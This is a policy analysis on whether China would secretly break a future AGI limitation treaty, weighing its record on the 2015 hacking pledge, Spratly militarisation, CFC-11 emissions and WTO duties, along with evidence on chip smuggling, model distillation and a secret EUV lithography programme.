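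China's leaders could be more tempted to cheat on an AGI agreement than they were on the ban on germ weapons in the 1980s, even if AGI work were harder to hide. Germ weapons added little to what China could already do with nuclear weapons, but its leaders might expect much more from AGI.

If the alleged 2020 test happened, it was a smaller kind of cheating, in which China used a known site and kept the explosion below the level that monitors reliably detect. The AI equivalent would be a training run somewhat above the legal limit in a declared data centre. A treaty's drafters could guard against this by setting the limit well below the dangerous level, so that a breach small enough to escape notice would also be too small to matter much.

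## China's record under cyber, maritime, trade and environmental commitments

China made most of its arms control promises before Xi Jinping took power in 2012, so they are limited evidence of how his government would treat an AI agreement. Xi himself made two later promises on 25 September 2015, beside President Obama in the White House Rose Garden. He said that his government would not support online theft of intellectual property and that China did not intend to militarise the Spratly Islands in the South China Sea. American officials have since accused China of breaking both promises. China's trade commitments and its ban on an ozone-destroying gas are also useful evidence, because other countries could check them more closely.

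We can judge how closely each case resembles a covert AI project by asking how precise the commitment was, whether the state or private firms broke it, whether they did so secretly or openly, how others found out, and what Beijing did next.

### The 2015 pledge on commercial hacking

American officials had long accused China of stealing business secrets from American companies and passing them to Chinese ones. In 2013, the security company Mandiant traced hacking against 141 firms to what it believed was one Chinese army unit. The United States indicted five army officers in May 2014, and by September 2015 journalists were reporting that it might impose sanctions. China then sent a senior delegation to Washington for four days of talks, according to *China’s Compliance with Certain Commitments on Intellectual Property* (Morrison, 2019), a memo for the Senate Finance Committee.

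The pledge followed within weeks. According to the White House fact sheet *President Xi Jinping’s State Visit to the United States* (2015), neither government would "conduct or knowingly support cyber-enabled theft of intellectual property", including trade secrets, "with the intent of providing competitive advantages to companies or commercial sectors".

This is fairly precise for a diplomatic text, but an accuser has to prove that someone stole business information, that the government did it or knew about it, and that the purpose was to help companies compete. If Chinese intelligence steals the design of a navigation system for the army to use, it has not broken the pledge.

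Xi also warned Obama that he could not guarantee the behaviour of 1.3 billion people. According to the White House transcript, *The President's News Conference With President Xi Jinping of China* (2015), Obama replied that he understood this but wanted Xi to show that the state was not sponsoring the theft. Neither side accepted inspections. They agreed to answer each other's requests for help with investigations, hold talks twice a year and set up a hotline.

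#### The fall in detected intrusions

FireEye's *Redline Drawn* (2016) is the best-known attempt to measure what happened next. FireEye, an American security company, reviewed 72 hacking groups that it suspected of working from China or for Chinese interests. It found 262 successful intrusions between early 2013 and mid-2016, 182 of them into American networks.

The monthly number of Chinese cyber-espionage incidents fell from more than 70 in April 2014 to fewer than five in May 2016, according to FCW's *Chinese cyber espionage drops steadily, report says* (2016). A Reuters report published by Fortune, *Chinese Economic Cyber-Espionage Plummets in U.S* (2016), said China appeared to be keeping its word.

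But FireEye's own data show the decline starting in mid-2014, more than a year before the pledge. There was a further dip just before Xi's visit, which FireEye thought Beijing might have arranged to avoid embarrassment. The pledge therefore cannot explain most of the fall. Analysts have offered several other explanations:

- **American pressure.** The decline began at about the time of the May 2014 indictments, and the threat of sanctions followed in 2015.
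- **Xi's reforms.** His anti-corruption campaign punished officials who used state resources for private gain, which probably included army hackers selling their services. He also brought military hacking under tighter central control.
- **Better concealment.** FireEye could count only the intrusions that it detected, mostly through its own customers, and more skilful hackers would leave fewer traces.
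- **Other targets.** Segal, in *The U.S.-China Cyber Espionage Deal One Year Later*, cites a report by the Russian company Kaspersky that Chinese hacking of Russia's defence, nuclear and aviation industries almost tripled in the first seven months of 2016.

Concealment probably does not explain the whole decline. Morrison reports that in August 2018 an American intelligence official told the Senate that Chinese activity was still at "significantly lower" volumes than before the pledge, and American intelligence agencies have sources that FireEye lacked. The timing is about equally consistent with American pressure and Xi's reforms, and the two may have worked together, since a leader who already wanted to discipline his army's hackers would have found it easier to promise Obama that they would stop.

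Damage may also have fallen less than the number of intrusions, because hackers who drop their least useful targets can steal nearly as much with far fewer break-ins. The US government has published no official figures on the thefts, so nobody outside it can compare the losses before and after the pledge.

#### The charges of renewed theft

In 2017 the US Justice Department charged people at Boyusec, a company in Guangzhou, with hacking Moody's Analytics, Siemens and Trimble, which makes satellite navigation equipment. According to The Strategist's *Careful what you wish for* (2018), prosecutors stressed that the technology stolen from Trimble had no military applications. This ruled out the easiest defence, that the theft was military espionage, which the pledge did not cover. Boyusec was nominally private but seems to have worked for the Ministry of State Security, China's civilian intelligence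 service, though the indictment did not accuse the Chinese government.

The department made that accusation in December 2018, in *Deputy Attorney General Rod J. Rosenstein Announces Charges Against Chinese Hackers*. Rosenstein said that two men from the hacking group APT10 had acted in association with the ministry and that their hacking violated the 2015 commitment. They allegedly broke into companies that store and manage data for other businesses, which gave them access to clients in at least a dozen countries, in fields from banking to mining. The campaign began before the commitment, but prosecutors said it continued until 2018.

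China had made Britain a similar promise in October 2015, and the G20 countries, including China, had endorsed the same rule that November. The British foreign secretary said that APT10's activities went against both commitments, according to The Jakarta Post's *US indicts Chinese govt hackers over attacks in 12 countries* (2018). China denied the charges. No court has tested the evidence, because the two men have never stood trial.

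Rosenstein also said that more than 90% of the department's economic espionage cases over the previous seven years involved China. This is weaker evidence of a broken pledge than it sounds, because about half of that period came before the September 2015 pledge and the cases include theft by employees as well as by hackers.

Specialists disagreed for some time about whether China had broken the pledge. In April 2018, The Strategist, the blog of the Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI), found "fairly limited evidence" of obvious violations, because so many known targets could also have had military value. The US Trade Representative had already declared a violation that spring. Yet *State Dept. 'monitoring China's adherence' to '15 agreement on espionage* (Mitchell, 2018) reported that in July the State Department would say only that it was "monitoring" China's adherence. The Diplomat's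 *Did the Obama-Xi Cyber Agreement Work?* (2018) cited a US counterintelligence report implying that the agreement might have limited the kind of theft it was meant to stop.

By September, ASPI had taken a harsher view. After interviewing officials and security companies, it concluded that China was "clearly, or likely to be, in breach" of its agreements with the United States, Australia and Germany. Segal added in *Is China Still Stealing Western Intellectual Property?* that much of the hacking had moved from the army to the Ministry of State Security, whose hackers chose their targets more carefully and were better at hiding.

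State-backed hacking for commercial purposes probably fell for two or three years, then resumed on a smaller scale, more skillfully and through contractors Beijing could disown. This breach probably happened, but by the grades used for arms control it is disputed, because China denies it and the evidence that officials knew about it is secret or untested.

China's follow-up was mixed. It reportedly arrested some hackers before the 2015 summit, though the Council on Foreign Relations' *Top Five Cyber Policy Developments 2015* notes that Beijing did not publicise the arrests and Washington did not confirm them. The promised talks took place in 2015, 2016 and 2017, but seem to have lapsed during the trade war. China never admitted to any hacking before the pledge. The Cipher Brief's *The U.S.-China Cyber Agreement* reports that many observers took this as a sign that it had changed its tactics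 only temporarily, since a government that admits nothing loses little by starting again. In 2026 Andrew Lohn of Georgetown University recalled the optimism around the pledge and said he now heard less of it (Lohn (2026), in *Chinese Acquisition of AI Technology*).

### Xi's statement on the Spratly Islands

China, Vietnam, the Philippines, Taiwan and others claim all or part of the Spratlys, a group of reefs and small islands. By September 2015 China had built seven artificial islands there. At the press conference with Obama, Xi said the construction did not "target or impact any country" and that "China does not intend to pursue militarization".

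The Diplomat's *It's Official Xi Jinping Breaks His Non-Militarization Pledge in the Spratlys* (2016) called Xi's remark "a pledge of sorts", which seems about right. Xi described an intention, set no limit on particular weapons and did not define militarisation. He made the remark in a speech, and the fact sheet that records the hacking pledge does not mention the islands. But he said it in public beside an American president who had just complained about militarisation, so he must have expected people to take it as an assurance. Xinhua, China's state news agency, reported it under the headline *China not to pursue militarization of Nansha Islands in South China Sea* (2015). Nansha is the Chinese name for the Spratlys.

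People soon described Xi's statement as broader than it was. The chairman's statement from a regional summit in November 2015 said Xi had renounced militarisation in the whole South China Sea, as Pacific Forum noted. The Diplomat's *Xi Jinping and Maritime Militarization* (2016) argued that Xi's statement covered only the Spratlys, so Chinese weapons in the Paracel Islands, farther north, did not contradict it. Claims that China broke the promise in the Paracels rely on the broader version.

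China built runways about three kilometres long on three reefs in the Spratlys, along with hangars for fighter aircraft. In December 2016 analysts at the Center for Strategic and International Studies published satellite images of anti-aircraft guns and other defensive weapons on all seven islands China had built there. In 2018 American news organisations, citing intelligence assessments, reported that China had installed anti-ship and anti-aircraft missiles on the three islands with runways.

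Beijing hid very little of this and mostly argued about what counted as militarisation. A few weeks after Xi's visit, a foreign ministry spokeswoman said there was "no such thing" as China militarising the islands (The Diplomat's *China Won’t ‘Militarize’ the South China Sea* (2015)). After the 2016 images appeared, the defence ministry said that the buildings were mainly civilian and that the weapons were legitimate self-defence. China could point out that other claimants also keep troops on islands in the area. *Defining Militarisation*, from the British defence institute RUSI, agrees that several countries are militarising the sea in the ordinary sense of the word, and adds that nobody knew what China meant by the term.

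In 2020 the US State Department accused China of failing to keep Xi's promise, according to Hanoi Times' *US accuses China of breaking promise not to militarize South China Sea*. The accusation is fair if we judge Xi's statement by what a reasonable listener would have understood. An air base with missiles is a military base, and other countries' smaller garrisons don't change that. But a court could enforce almost nothing in the statement, and Xi could always say his intentions had changed.

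China was just as open in rejecting a legally binding ruling on the same waters. In July 2016, an international tribunal ruled under the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, which China has ratified, that China's claims to historic rights over much of the South China Sea had no legal basis. China had refused to take part in the case, arguing that the tribunal had no jurisdiction, and it said it would not accept the ruling.

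Satellites played a large part in exposing the weapons, but exposing them did not get them removed. Other governments could see the runways in 2015 and the guns in 2016, and none was willing to risk a war or a serious economic conflict over them. An AI agreement could fail in the same way if Beijing openly trained a model above the limit and insisted that the limit did not apply to it.

### Banned CFC-11 emissions

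CFC-11, a gas once widely used to make insulating foam, destroys the ozone layer. The Montreal Protocol, an almost universal treaty, required all countries to end production by 2010, apart from small exemptions. China reported that it had stopped production in 2007. This commitment was very clear, unlike Xi's remark about the Spratlys.

Scientists discovered the breach by measuring CFC-11 in the air at stations around the world, as Stephen Montzka and colleagues (2018) reported in *An unexpected and persistent increase in global emissions of ozone-depleting CFC-11*. The concentration of the gas had been falling steadily, because old foam and refrigerators were leaking less of it each year, but after 2012 the decline slowed by about half. They estimated that global emissions were about 13,000 tonnes a year higher than before, give or take 5,000, a rise of about a quarter. Old products could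 not easily account for that increase, so somebody was probably making the gas again.

The gap between CFC-11 concentrations in the northern and southern hemispheres also widened, which pointed to a northern source. At Mauna Loa in Hawaii, CFC-11 began to rise and fall together with other industrial chemicals in air that had come from eastern Asia. This evidence was not enough to identify a country.

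*Increase in CFC-11 emissions from eastern China based on atmospheric observations* (Rigby et al., 2019) narrowed down the source of the emissions using two closer stations, at Gosan in South Korea and on the Japanese island of Hateruma. The stations record short spikes when polluted air passes over. The researchers used weather data to trace where the air had been on previous days, then calculated which pattern of emissions on the ground would best reproduce the spikes. Eastern China released about 7,000 (±3,000) tonnes more CFC-11 a year in 2014–2017 than in 2008–2012. Most of the increase came from around Shandong and Hebei provinces.

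That accounted for at least 40% to 60% of the global rise. The rest could have come from other parts of China or other countries, because the two stations cannot detect emissions from western China and large parts of the world have no suitable monitoring.

#### Factories rather than the state

The atmospheric data could show where the gas came from but not who released it. The Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, contacted Chinese foam companies in 2018, and 18 in ten provinces admitted using CFC-11. They said it was cheaper than the legal alternatives and made better foam. The *New York Times* found similar accounts in Shandong.

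This explains the emissions without assuming any decision in Beijing. The factories had an obvious reason to cheat, whereas any benefit to the central government from cheaper foam would not have been worth the embarrassment. But some local officials were involved. One company told the campaigners that officials phoned before environmental inspections so it could shut down for the day. An AI laboratory that officials protected in this way would count as a covert project, even if Xi knew nothing about it.

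Beijing's first response was partly defensive. In a nationwide inspection in 2018, the government checked more than a thousand companies and reported only a handful of violators, far too few to explain the measurements. But the government also closed illegal production sites, tightened controls on the chemicals needed to make CFC-11 and began prosecutions. In 2020 a court in Zhejiang province sentenced a factory owner to ten months in prison.

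Emissions then fell quickly. Sunyoung Park and colleagues (2021), in *A decline in emissions of CFC-11 and related chemicals from eastern China*, used the same two stations and estimated that the region released about 5,000 tonnes in 2019, some 10,000 tonnes a year less than in 2014–2017 and slightly below the level before the rise. Global emissions fell by about a quarter between 2018 and 2019, according to a second study by Montzka and colleagues. The researchers could not prove that enforcement caused the decline, but the timing fits that explanation and no other is as good.

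China therefore broke the treaty in the sense that it failed to control its own territory, and it stopped most of the violation once foreigners had exposed it. This was easier because other countries could monitor the gas from their own territory, where China could not block the evidence, and because Beijing gave up little by stopping. Even so, the first published finding came about five years after the rise began. That delay would matter far more for AI than for the ozone layer, which recovers slowly.

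### World Trade Organization duties

China joined the World Trade Organization (WTO) in 2001 and accepted hundreds of detailed obligations. Member governments can sue one another, panels of trade lawyers decide the cases, and a winner may raise tariffs if the loser does not comply. This makes the WTO the best test of how China behaves when an outside body can rule against it.

China usually takes some action after losing a dispute at the World Trade Organization (WTO). In *Disciplining China's Trade Practices at the WTO* (2018), James Bacchus, Simon Lester and Huan Zhu counted 22 completed disputes against China. China had taken some step towards opening its market in all but one, which the complaining country had not pursued. Bacchus is a former judge on the WTO's appeals body. The count does not measure how much trade followed.

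Two trade disputes show how much the results of rulings against China can vary. In 2014, China lost a case over its limits on exports of rare earths, metals used in magnets and electronics. It ended the quotas and export taxes within a year, as the ruling required. In 2012, it had lost a case over the monopoly it gave a Chinese company, UnionPay, on clearing certain card transactions. Beijing took until 2015 to announce that foreign companies could apply for licences, and the first licence went to a joint venture of American Express in 2020. By then, Chinese customers mostly paid by phone through Alipay and WeChat.

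China again restricted rare earth exports in 2025, during a tariff war with the United States. It required export licences for several rare earths on grounds of national security, and WTO rules treat such licences more leniently than quotas. China thereby regained much of its earlier power over foreign buyers without restoring the old measures.

#### Pressure to hand over technology

The most serious American complaint concerns technology transfer. When China joined the World Trade Organization, it promised that officials would not make approval of a foreign investment depend on the company handing over its technology. China revised its laws to match, but the new versions still "encouraged" companies to transfer technology. By 2002, American businesses worried that officials would treat this as a requirement.

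Much of the alleged pressure on foreign companies to hand over technology is unwritten. Officials can delay a permit or suggest that a project would go better with a local partner, and companies are afraid to complain because they will need more permits. In 2018 the US Trade Representative concluded that China also used ownership rules to force technology transfers. In some industries foreign companies could operate only through joint ventures, and their Chinese partners could then press them for their technology.

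Morrison lists eight times between 2010 and 2016 when China promised the United States not to do this. The repetition suggests that the United States was not convinced China was keeping its promise. The last two promises covered only "generally applicable policies or practices", so they did not rule out officials pressing individual companies.

Even so, the United States did not bring a WTO case against these unwritten practices, which would have been hard to prove. When it challenged China's written rules on technology licensing in 2018, China repealed the disputed provisions the following year. China also passed a law that forbids officials to force technology transfers. Like the earlier promises, though, the law depends on officials whom no independent court supervises.

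A good deal of evidence therefore supports Dodge and Hochberg's charge that China takes the benefits of trade agreements and avoids the burdens, but they go too far when they also describe China as "ignoring" the rules. China mostly obeys specific rulings and protects its industries in ways that no ruling has yet covered. Other large economies do some of this too. The United States lost a long case over its cotton subsidies and in 2014 paid Brazil $300 million to drop it. It has also blocked the appointment of appeal judges, which has left the WTO unable to hear appeals since 2019. Chinese officials can do more without written rules, which makes China's evasion harder to document.

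### Which pattern recurs, and which bears on AI

| Case | Was the commitment precise? | Secret or open? | State or firms? | How others found out | What Beijing did next |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial hacking (2015) | Fairly, but it depends on knowledge and intent | Secret | Intelligence service and contractors, according to US charges | Security companies, US intelligence, prosecutors | Denied it; hacking fell, then partly resumed |
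| Spratly Islands (2015) | No | Mostly open | State | Satellite images | Called the weapons self-defence and kept building |
| CFC-11 (ban complete by 2010) | Yes | Secret | Private factories, with help from some local officials | Air monitoring in South Korea, Japan and elsewhere | Inspected and prosecuted; emissions fell |
| WTO duties (2001) | Mostly; weaker on unwritten pressure | Laws open, pressure on companies hidden | State at several levels | Complaints by companies, WTO cases | Changed the rules it lost over; often kept protection by other means |

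Beijing has most often exploited vague or narrow wording. It did so over "militarization" and technology transfer, and the terms "knowingly" and "competitive advantages" in the hacking pledge left it room to do the same. This matters mainly for loosely worded AI proposals, such as the calls to "pace the frontier", which China could sidestep without hiding anything. It would have less room under the numerical limits in MIRI's draft treaty, although the draft's ban on research would lead to the same arguments as "militarization" did.

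Weak local enforcement is probably less of a danger for AI than it was for CFC-11. Thousands of small workshops could use a banned gas, but few Chinese companies can afford frontier development, and the government already watches those few closely. However, a training run just above MIRI's limit would need far fewer chips than frontier development, and a company might manage it with help from a friendly provincial government. A treaty that forbade governments only to "knowingly support" such runs would have the same weakness as the hacking pledge. It would be safer to make each government answerable for every large run on its territory, as the Montreal Protocol does for CFCs.

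Only the hacking case looks like a secret breach by the state, and it is the best evidence here that China would cheat. Xi made the promise personally, and within about three years his intelligence service was probably helping to break it. The alleged biological weapons programme, the closest parallel in arms control, dates from an earlier generation of leaders, so the hacking case is better evidence about the present ones.

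The cyber pledge is still an imperfect guide to a hidden AI project. Governments expect each other to spy, and a hacking team needs little more than skilled people and computers, so Beijing could easily break the pledge and deny it. The pledge also had no inspections or agreed penalty. The hacking seems to have fallen while Washington was indicting officers and threatening sanctions, and some of it came back when American attention had moved to Russia and then to tariffs. A similar promise about AI, backed only by talks and a hotline, would deserve little trust.

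## What direct evidence of a secret Chinese AGI project exists

No public document, satellite image, intelligence finding or first-hand account shows a covert AGI project in China. There is good public evidence that Chinese companies, smugglers and at least one state programme have hidden other work on advanced technology, some of it involving the chips a covert project would need.

No limit on frontier development is in force, so nobody can have seen China break one. What investigators could find today is more limited:

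- **A hidden project.** Evidence might be purchase records for tens of thousands of chips at a site that Beijing does not acknowledge, or an engineer's account of training a model there. There would also have to be some sign that officials knew.
- **A plan to cheat.** An example would be an order telling a ministry which chips to leave off the inventory it would declare under a treaty.
- **Practice in concealment.** Smuggling routes, false identities and disguised internet traffic show skills that a covert project would need. They don't show that anyone is using those skills to hide one.

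A model that outsiders can't use is not enough to show that a secret AGI project exists. Carlos Perez of TrustedSec, an American security company, told The Cipher Brief that China runs models it has not made public, so others have "limited visibility" into what they can do. He thought the real gap between the United States and China could be smaller or larger than public comparisons suggest. American companies also hold models back. In April 2026, Lohn pointed out that China could not test Mythos, a new Anthropic model, without stealing it.

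### What American intelligence agencies have published

The China chapter of the *Annual Threat Assessment of the U.S. Intelligence Community* (2025), an unclassified report from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), contains nothing about AGI or a hidden AI effort. The assessment judged that China "almost certainly" had a national strategy to become the world's most influential AI power by 2030. It reported that China was pursuing AI for smart cities, mass surveillance, health care, scientific research and weapons. It also judged that the Chinese army probably planned to use language models to create fake news, imitate people and help attack computer networks.

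A year later, the U.S. Intelligence Community (2026) wrote less about China's aims in AI. The agencies called China the most capable competitor and repeated the 2030 goal. They said China is using its talent, data and government money to spread AI at home and abroad. Again, they mentioned neither AGI nor a covert project.

In the 2026 assessment, the agencies expect some countries to challenge arms control by "avoiding, abandoning, or subverting existing or future agreements". A hawk could cite this as a forecast of cheating on agreements that nobody has signed yet, but the passage is about weapons of mass destruction and the only country it names is Russia. In 2025, the agencies described China as more cautious than Russia, Iran and North Korea about risking its economic and diplomatic image.

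Little can be inferred from what the agencies left out. Both assessments focus on threats in the following year, so a project that might produce AGI in five years could fall outside their scope. In both, the agencies also offer policymakers more information in a classified setting.

The agencies also leave out threats they plainly know about. In 2025 they named Volt Typhoon and Salt Typhoon, two Chinese hacking campaigns against American infrastructure and telephone networks, but in 2026 they named neither, although they wrote that China was still preparing for cyberattacks on the United States. The National Interest (2026) criticised them for hedging on specific ongoing operations. Defense One's *US intelligence elevates AI as a top global threat in new report* (2026) noted that the agencies also left out AI-generated disinformation, which they had described in 2025.

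### Laboratories that announce their aims

The best-documented state-backed AGI work in China is public. William Hannas, a former CIA officer, and Huey-Meei Chang study Chinese science at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), mainly by reading what Chinese institutions publish in Chinese. In January 2025, they and Daniel Chou published a study of Wuhan, where local officials, state research institutes and companies are building AI into factories, commerce and the supervision of social life. Researchers in Wuhan hope that systems that learn from the real world this way will become steadily more general. Hannas and his colleagues see this as a route to AGI that depends less on ever larger language models.

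Another state-backed laboratory, the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, is named after its goal and has a website in English. In 2023, its director, Zhu Songchun, urged the government to treat AGI like "two bombs, one satellite", the programme that gave China nuclear weapons, missiles and its first satellite. The comparison is somewhat worrying because that programme was highly secret. But Zhu made his appeal publicly, and he would have had less reason to make it if he had known that such an effort was already under way.

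These laboratories are therefore some evidence that China seeks AGI, which the next section examines, but very little evidence that it hides the work. A public institute could still have a secret department. The Wuhan study also matters because, if researchers could reach AGI with far less computing power than American companies use, a hidden project could be much smaller and outsiders would be less likely to find it.

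It would be more worrying if Chinese researchers suddenly stopped publishing. In 1942, the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that Western scientists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission, and he wrote to Stalin that they must be working on a bomb. Chinese AI companies still publish many papers and release many of their models for anyone to download. In one sign of tighter control, the *Wall Street Journal* reported in early 2025 that Chinese authorities were telling leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid visiting the United States. That would help protect a secret project, but it would also protect ordinary trade secrets and keep valuable people from being arrested or recruited abroad.

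### What the Chinese army buys

Chinese military units publish many of their purchases, and two CSET studies have examined them. *Harnessed Lightning* (2021), by Ryan Fedasiuk, Jennifer Melot and Ben Murphy, identified 343 AI contracts from 2020. *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (2025), by Cole McFaul, Sam Bresnick and Chou, examined 2,857 AI-related contract awards from 2023 and 2024. These records show the military buying AI for particular military jobs. According to DefenseScoop (2025), the Pentagon's 2025 report on China describes similar uses, including unmanned systems, intelligence and surveillance.

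None of this is evidence of an AGI project, but it isn't strong evidence against one either, because a military unit would be unlikely to advertise for suppliers to a covert project. Public contracts are more useful for tracking less secret purchases, such as drones and translation software.

In September 2026, Anthropic alleged that some Chinese laboratories had routed their users to its Claude model to collect the exchanges as training data. Some of those users came from China's armed forces and defence companies, and they entered weapons plans and sensitive surveillance data, according to Hindustan Times' *Deep mutual distrust will scupper US-China co-operation on AI*. They may have thought they were using a Chinese model, but either way they were using commercial services for sensitive work. They would have had less reason to do so if the army could offer them something much better. This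 is only a hint that the army has no such model, since a secret one might be open to very few people.

### Smuggled chips

A covert project would need chips that other governments had not counted, and Chinese buyers have acquired many of them. American export controls have restricted sales of the best AI chips to China since October 2022. According to Epoch AI, a research group, a late 2023 analysis by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, suggested that smuggling was still fairly limited. The United States had just tightened the controls, which made smuggling more attractive. In 2024, several newspapers found widespread evidence of banned chips entering China.

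In CNAS's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (June 2025), Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist argue that smuggling has probably grown enough to undermine US export controls significantly. According to CNAS's announcement, they estimate that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips were smuggled into China in 2024, with a median of about 140,000. Nobody has a count, so they combined public evidence with a probabilistic model. The range is so wide that inspectors with a list of China's declared chips could not say even roughly how many undeclared chips to expect.

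Even the lowest figure would matter under a strict treaty. If 10,000 smuggled chips as powerful as the H100 were gathered in one place and ran at half their peak performance, three months of training would use about 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is forty times the ceiling in MIRI's draft treaty.

No public evidence shows that anyone has gathered smuggled chips for a hidden state project. The known buyers are varied, and some bought openly. In January 2024, Reuters found public tenders showing that Chinese universities, state institutes and military bodies had bought small numbers of banned Nvidia chips.

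The smugglers are skilled. Gregory Allen, an AI specialist at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), told a House committee about deals for H100 chips worth more than $100 million. He also cited an investigation by the news site The Information, which reported that when smugglers learned of a coming inspection, they copied the serial numbers of servers already in China onto other servers for the inspectors to find. CSIS's *Mapping the Chip Smuggling Pipeline and Improving Export Control Compliance* argues that smugglers combine several such tricks, which makes evasion harder to spot, and that it is probably more common than people suspect. A treaty inspector would face the same serial-number trick and would need a way to identify the chip itself rather than the label.

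The extent of Beijing's involvement is less clear. Allen describes China as relying on "its network of smugglers", which suggests official direction. But Lohn describes Chinese companies smuggling in billions of dollars' worth of chips despite restrictions by both the US and Chinese governments. Beijing wants its companies to buy Chinese chips, even if that means shortages. Washington loosened its controls in late 2025, but in April 2026 the US commerce secretary told the Senate that China had not yet bought any of the newly permitted chips.

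A government secretly racing to build AGI would probably not refuse good chips. It could be keeping them from ordinary companies while supplying a secret site by other routes, but that would be a damaging way to hide a project, because the shortage slows the whole industry.

Chip smuggling breaks American law, not a promise China has made, no matter who directs it. It shows that people in China can move large amounts of hardware past a foreign government. Hiding chips from inspectors inside China would be easier in some ways, since the chips would not have to cross a border. But a covert project would also have to keep thousands of chips running undetected for months, which is harder than getting a shipment through once.

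### Distillation and the September 2026 accusation

In the most serious official accusation about Chinese AI so far, the National Security Agency (NSA), the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency said on 8 September 2026 that six Chinese companies had used American models to train their own without permission. They named DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI, and said the companies had extracted billions of tokens (small pieces of text) since 2024, according to Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026).

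In *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary* (2026), Helen Toner, who heads CSET and used to sit on OpenAI's board, cited Anthropic's finding that three of the companies had used more than 24,000 accounts for over 16 million exchanges with its models. Mahmood reports that MiniMax accounted for more than 13 million of those exchanges.

The companies tried to hide this by spreading their requests across model providers, cloud platforms and resellers so that no single provider would see the whole pattern, MeriTalk reported. The agencies could still list which American models each company had targeted and how it had disguised its requests, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. The Americans had an advantage that they would not have with a covert project, because the requests passed through American companies' own computers.

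The agencies also judged that the Chinese government was probably aware of the distillation. No other public evidence comes closer to showing that officials knew of hidden AI work. But awareness would not mean that the government directed the distillation, and the companies hid only their method. The models they trained are on public sale or free to download. China's commerce ministry did not deny the distillation, but defended the practice as normal in the industry and threatened to retaliate if the United States punished the companies.

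The ministry is partly right. Toner explains that American companies routinely distil their own large models into smaller, cheaper ones, and that academics distil other people's models for research. The American companies object when a competitor distils their models, which breaks their terms of service. Lohn told the US-China Commission in April that it was not certain whether American law prohibits this.

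American officials and specialists disagree about how much the Chinese companies depend on distillation. The agencies called it "the core—not merely a supplement" of the companies' strategy, CyberScoop reported. Mahmood agrees, arguing that Chinese models have stayed about seven months behind American ones too consistently for independent invention to explain, whereas copying would explain it. In April, Toner had thought it unlikely that distillation was even the main reason Chinese companies keep up. She called Chinese engineers innovative and pointed out that distillation cannot copy a whole model. The agencies wrote later and may know more, but they were also making a case to the public.

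Neither side mentions that their disagreement also affects whether a covert project could succeed. If the agencies are right that Chinese companies rely on copying American models, a hidden Chinese project would lose that help once American companies stopped releasing stronger models under a mutual limit. Their charge, if true, makes China look less trustworthy, but it also makes a successful secret project less likely. If Toner is right, Chinese laboratories could get further on their own.

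### A secret programme for chipmaking machines

The strongest evidence that Beijing can run a large technology project in secret is its work on chipmaking machines. In December 2025, Reuters reported that Chinese engineers had built a working prototype of an extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machine in a guarded laboratory in Shenzhen. The most advanced chips require these machines, which print circuits with EUV light. Only the Dutch company ASML sells them, and it is barred from selling them to China.

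Unnamed people with knowledge of the project told Reuters that a team including former ASML engineers finished the prototype in early 2025. It produced the right kind of light but had not yet made a working chip. The government was aiming for working chips by 2028, though people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic. Huawei coordinated companies and state institutes that employed thousands of engineers, and a close associate of Xi Jinping oversaw the wider chip strategy. One recruit from ASML received an identity card in a false name and met former colleagues in the laboratory who were also using false names.

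If the report is accurate, China deliberately hid a strategically important state project from other governments, and that project involved far more people than an AI laboratory needs. This would be serious evidence that Xi's government could organise a covert AGI project.

It does not show that China would cheat on an agreement. China had never promised not to build such machines, and it had openly said it wanted to make its own advanced chips. The United States and its allies were trying to stop it, so secrecy was a sensible way to protect suppliers from sanctions and engineers from pressure. Under an AI treaty, China would instead be hiding the work from governments it had promised to be open with.

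The EUV project did leak, but slowly. Reuters reported on the prototype months after it was finished and described it as the result of a six-year effort. Lohn says such a project has to involve many knowledgeable people because an EUV machine is very hard to build, even with stolen designs, and keeping it running takes decades of experience that exists mainly in engineers' heads. China had to recruit people who had worked abroad and still had friends and former colleagues there. An AGI project would depend less on such recruits, because China trains many excellent AI researchers at home, so it might leak even more slowly.

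The programme is also evidence that public intelligence reports reveal little. In March 2025, around the time the prototype was reportedly finished, American agencies wrote that China would struggle to mass-produce advanced chips without EUV machines, but did not mention that China was building one. They may not have known, or they may have chosen not to disclose it. Either way, the lack of any mention of a covert AGI project in their public reports is weaker evidence against one than it seems.

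China has also been secretive about large computers. In 2021, a Chinese team won the Gordon Bell Prize, the best-known award in supercomputing, for work on a new Sunway machine that China had never entered in the public ranking of the world's fastest computers. The United States imposed sanctions on several Chinese supercomputing centres that year, which gave China a reason not to publicize the machine.

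The next year, researchers reported that they had used the new Sunway to train an AI model with 14.5 trillion parameters at more than 10¹⁸ operations a second. At that speed, three months of training would use about 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, roughly twice what DeepSeek-R1 took and eight times MIRI's ceiling. So a Chinese state centre had an unannounced computer that could have exceeded the draft treaty's limit without any Nvidia chips. Much of what outsiders know about the machine comes from scientists who used it and wanted to publish their work. A covert project would have to forbid publication, which might deter some of the best researchers from joining.

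### How much weight "nothing found" carries

A short calculation shows how far finding no covert project should lower our estimate that one exists. Let *p* be the probability that a covert project exists, as we would have put it before anyone looked, and let *d* be the chance that a real one would have left traces that somebody found. If nobody has found any, the new probability is

p(1 − d) / [p(1 − d) + (1 − p)]

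Suppose we start with a 30% probability that a secret project exists, and a 50% chance that such a project would have left traces that we would have found. The probability that a project exists and has stayed hidden is then 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15, and the probability that there is no project is 0.7. Since we have found nothing, the probability that a project exists falls to 0.15 / (0.15 + 0.7), or about 18%.

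The table gives the result for other starting points. All the numbers are invented.

| Estimate before looking | 10% chance of traces | 50% chance of traces | 90% chance of traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9% | 5% | 1% |
| 30% | 28% | 18% | 4% |
| 60% | 57% | 43% | 13% |

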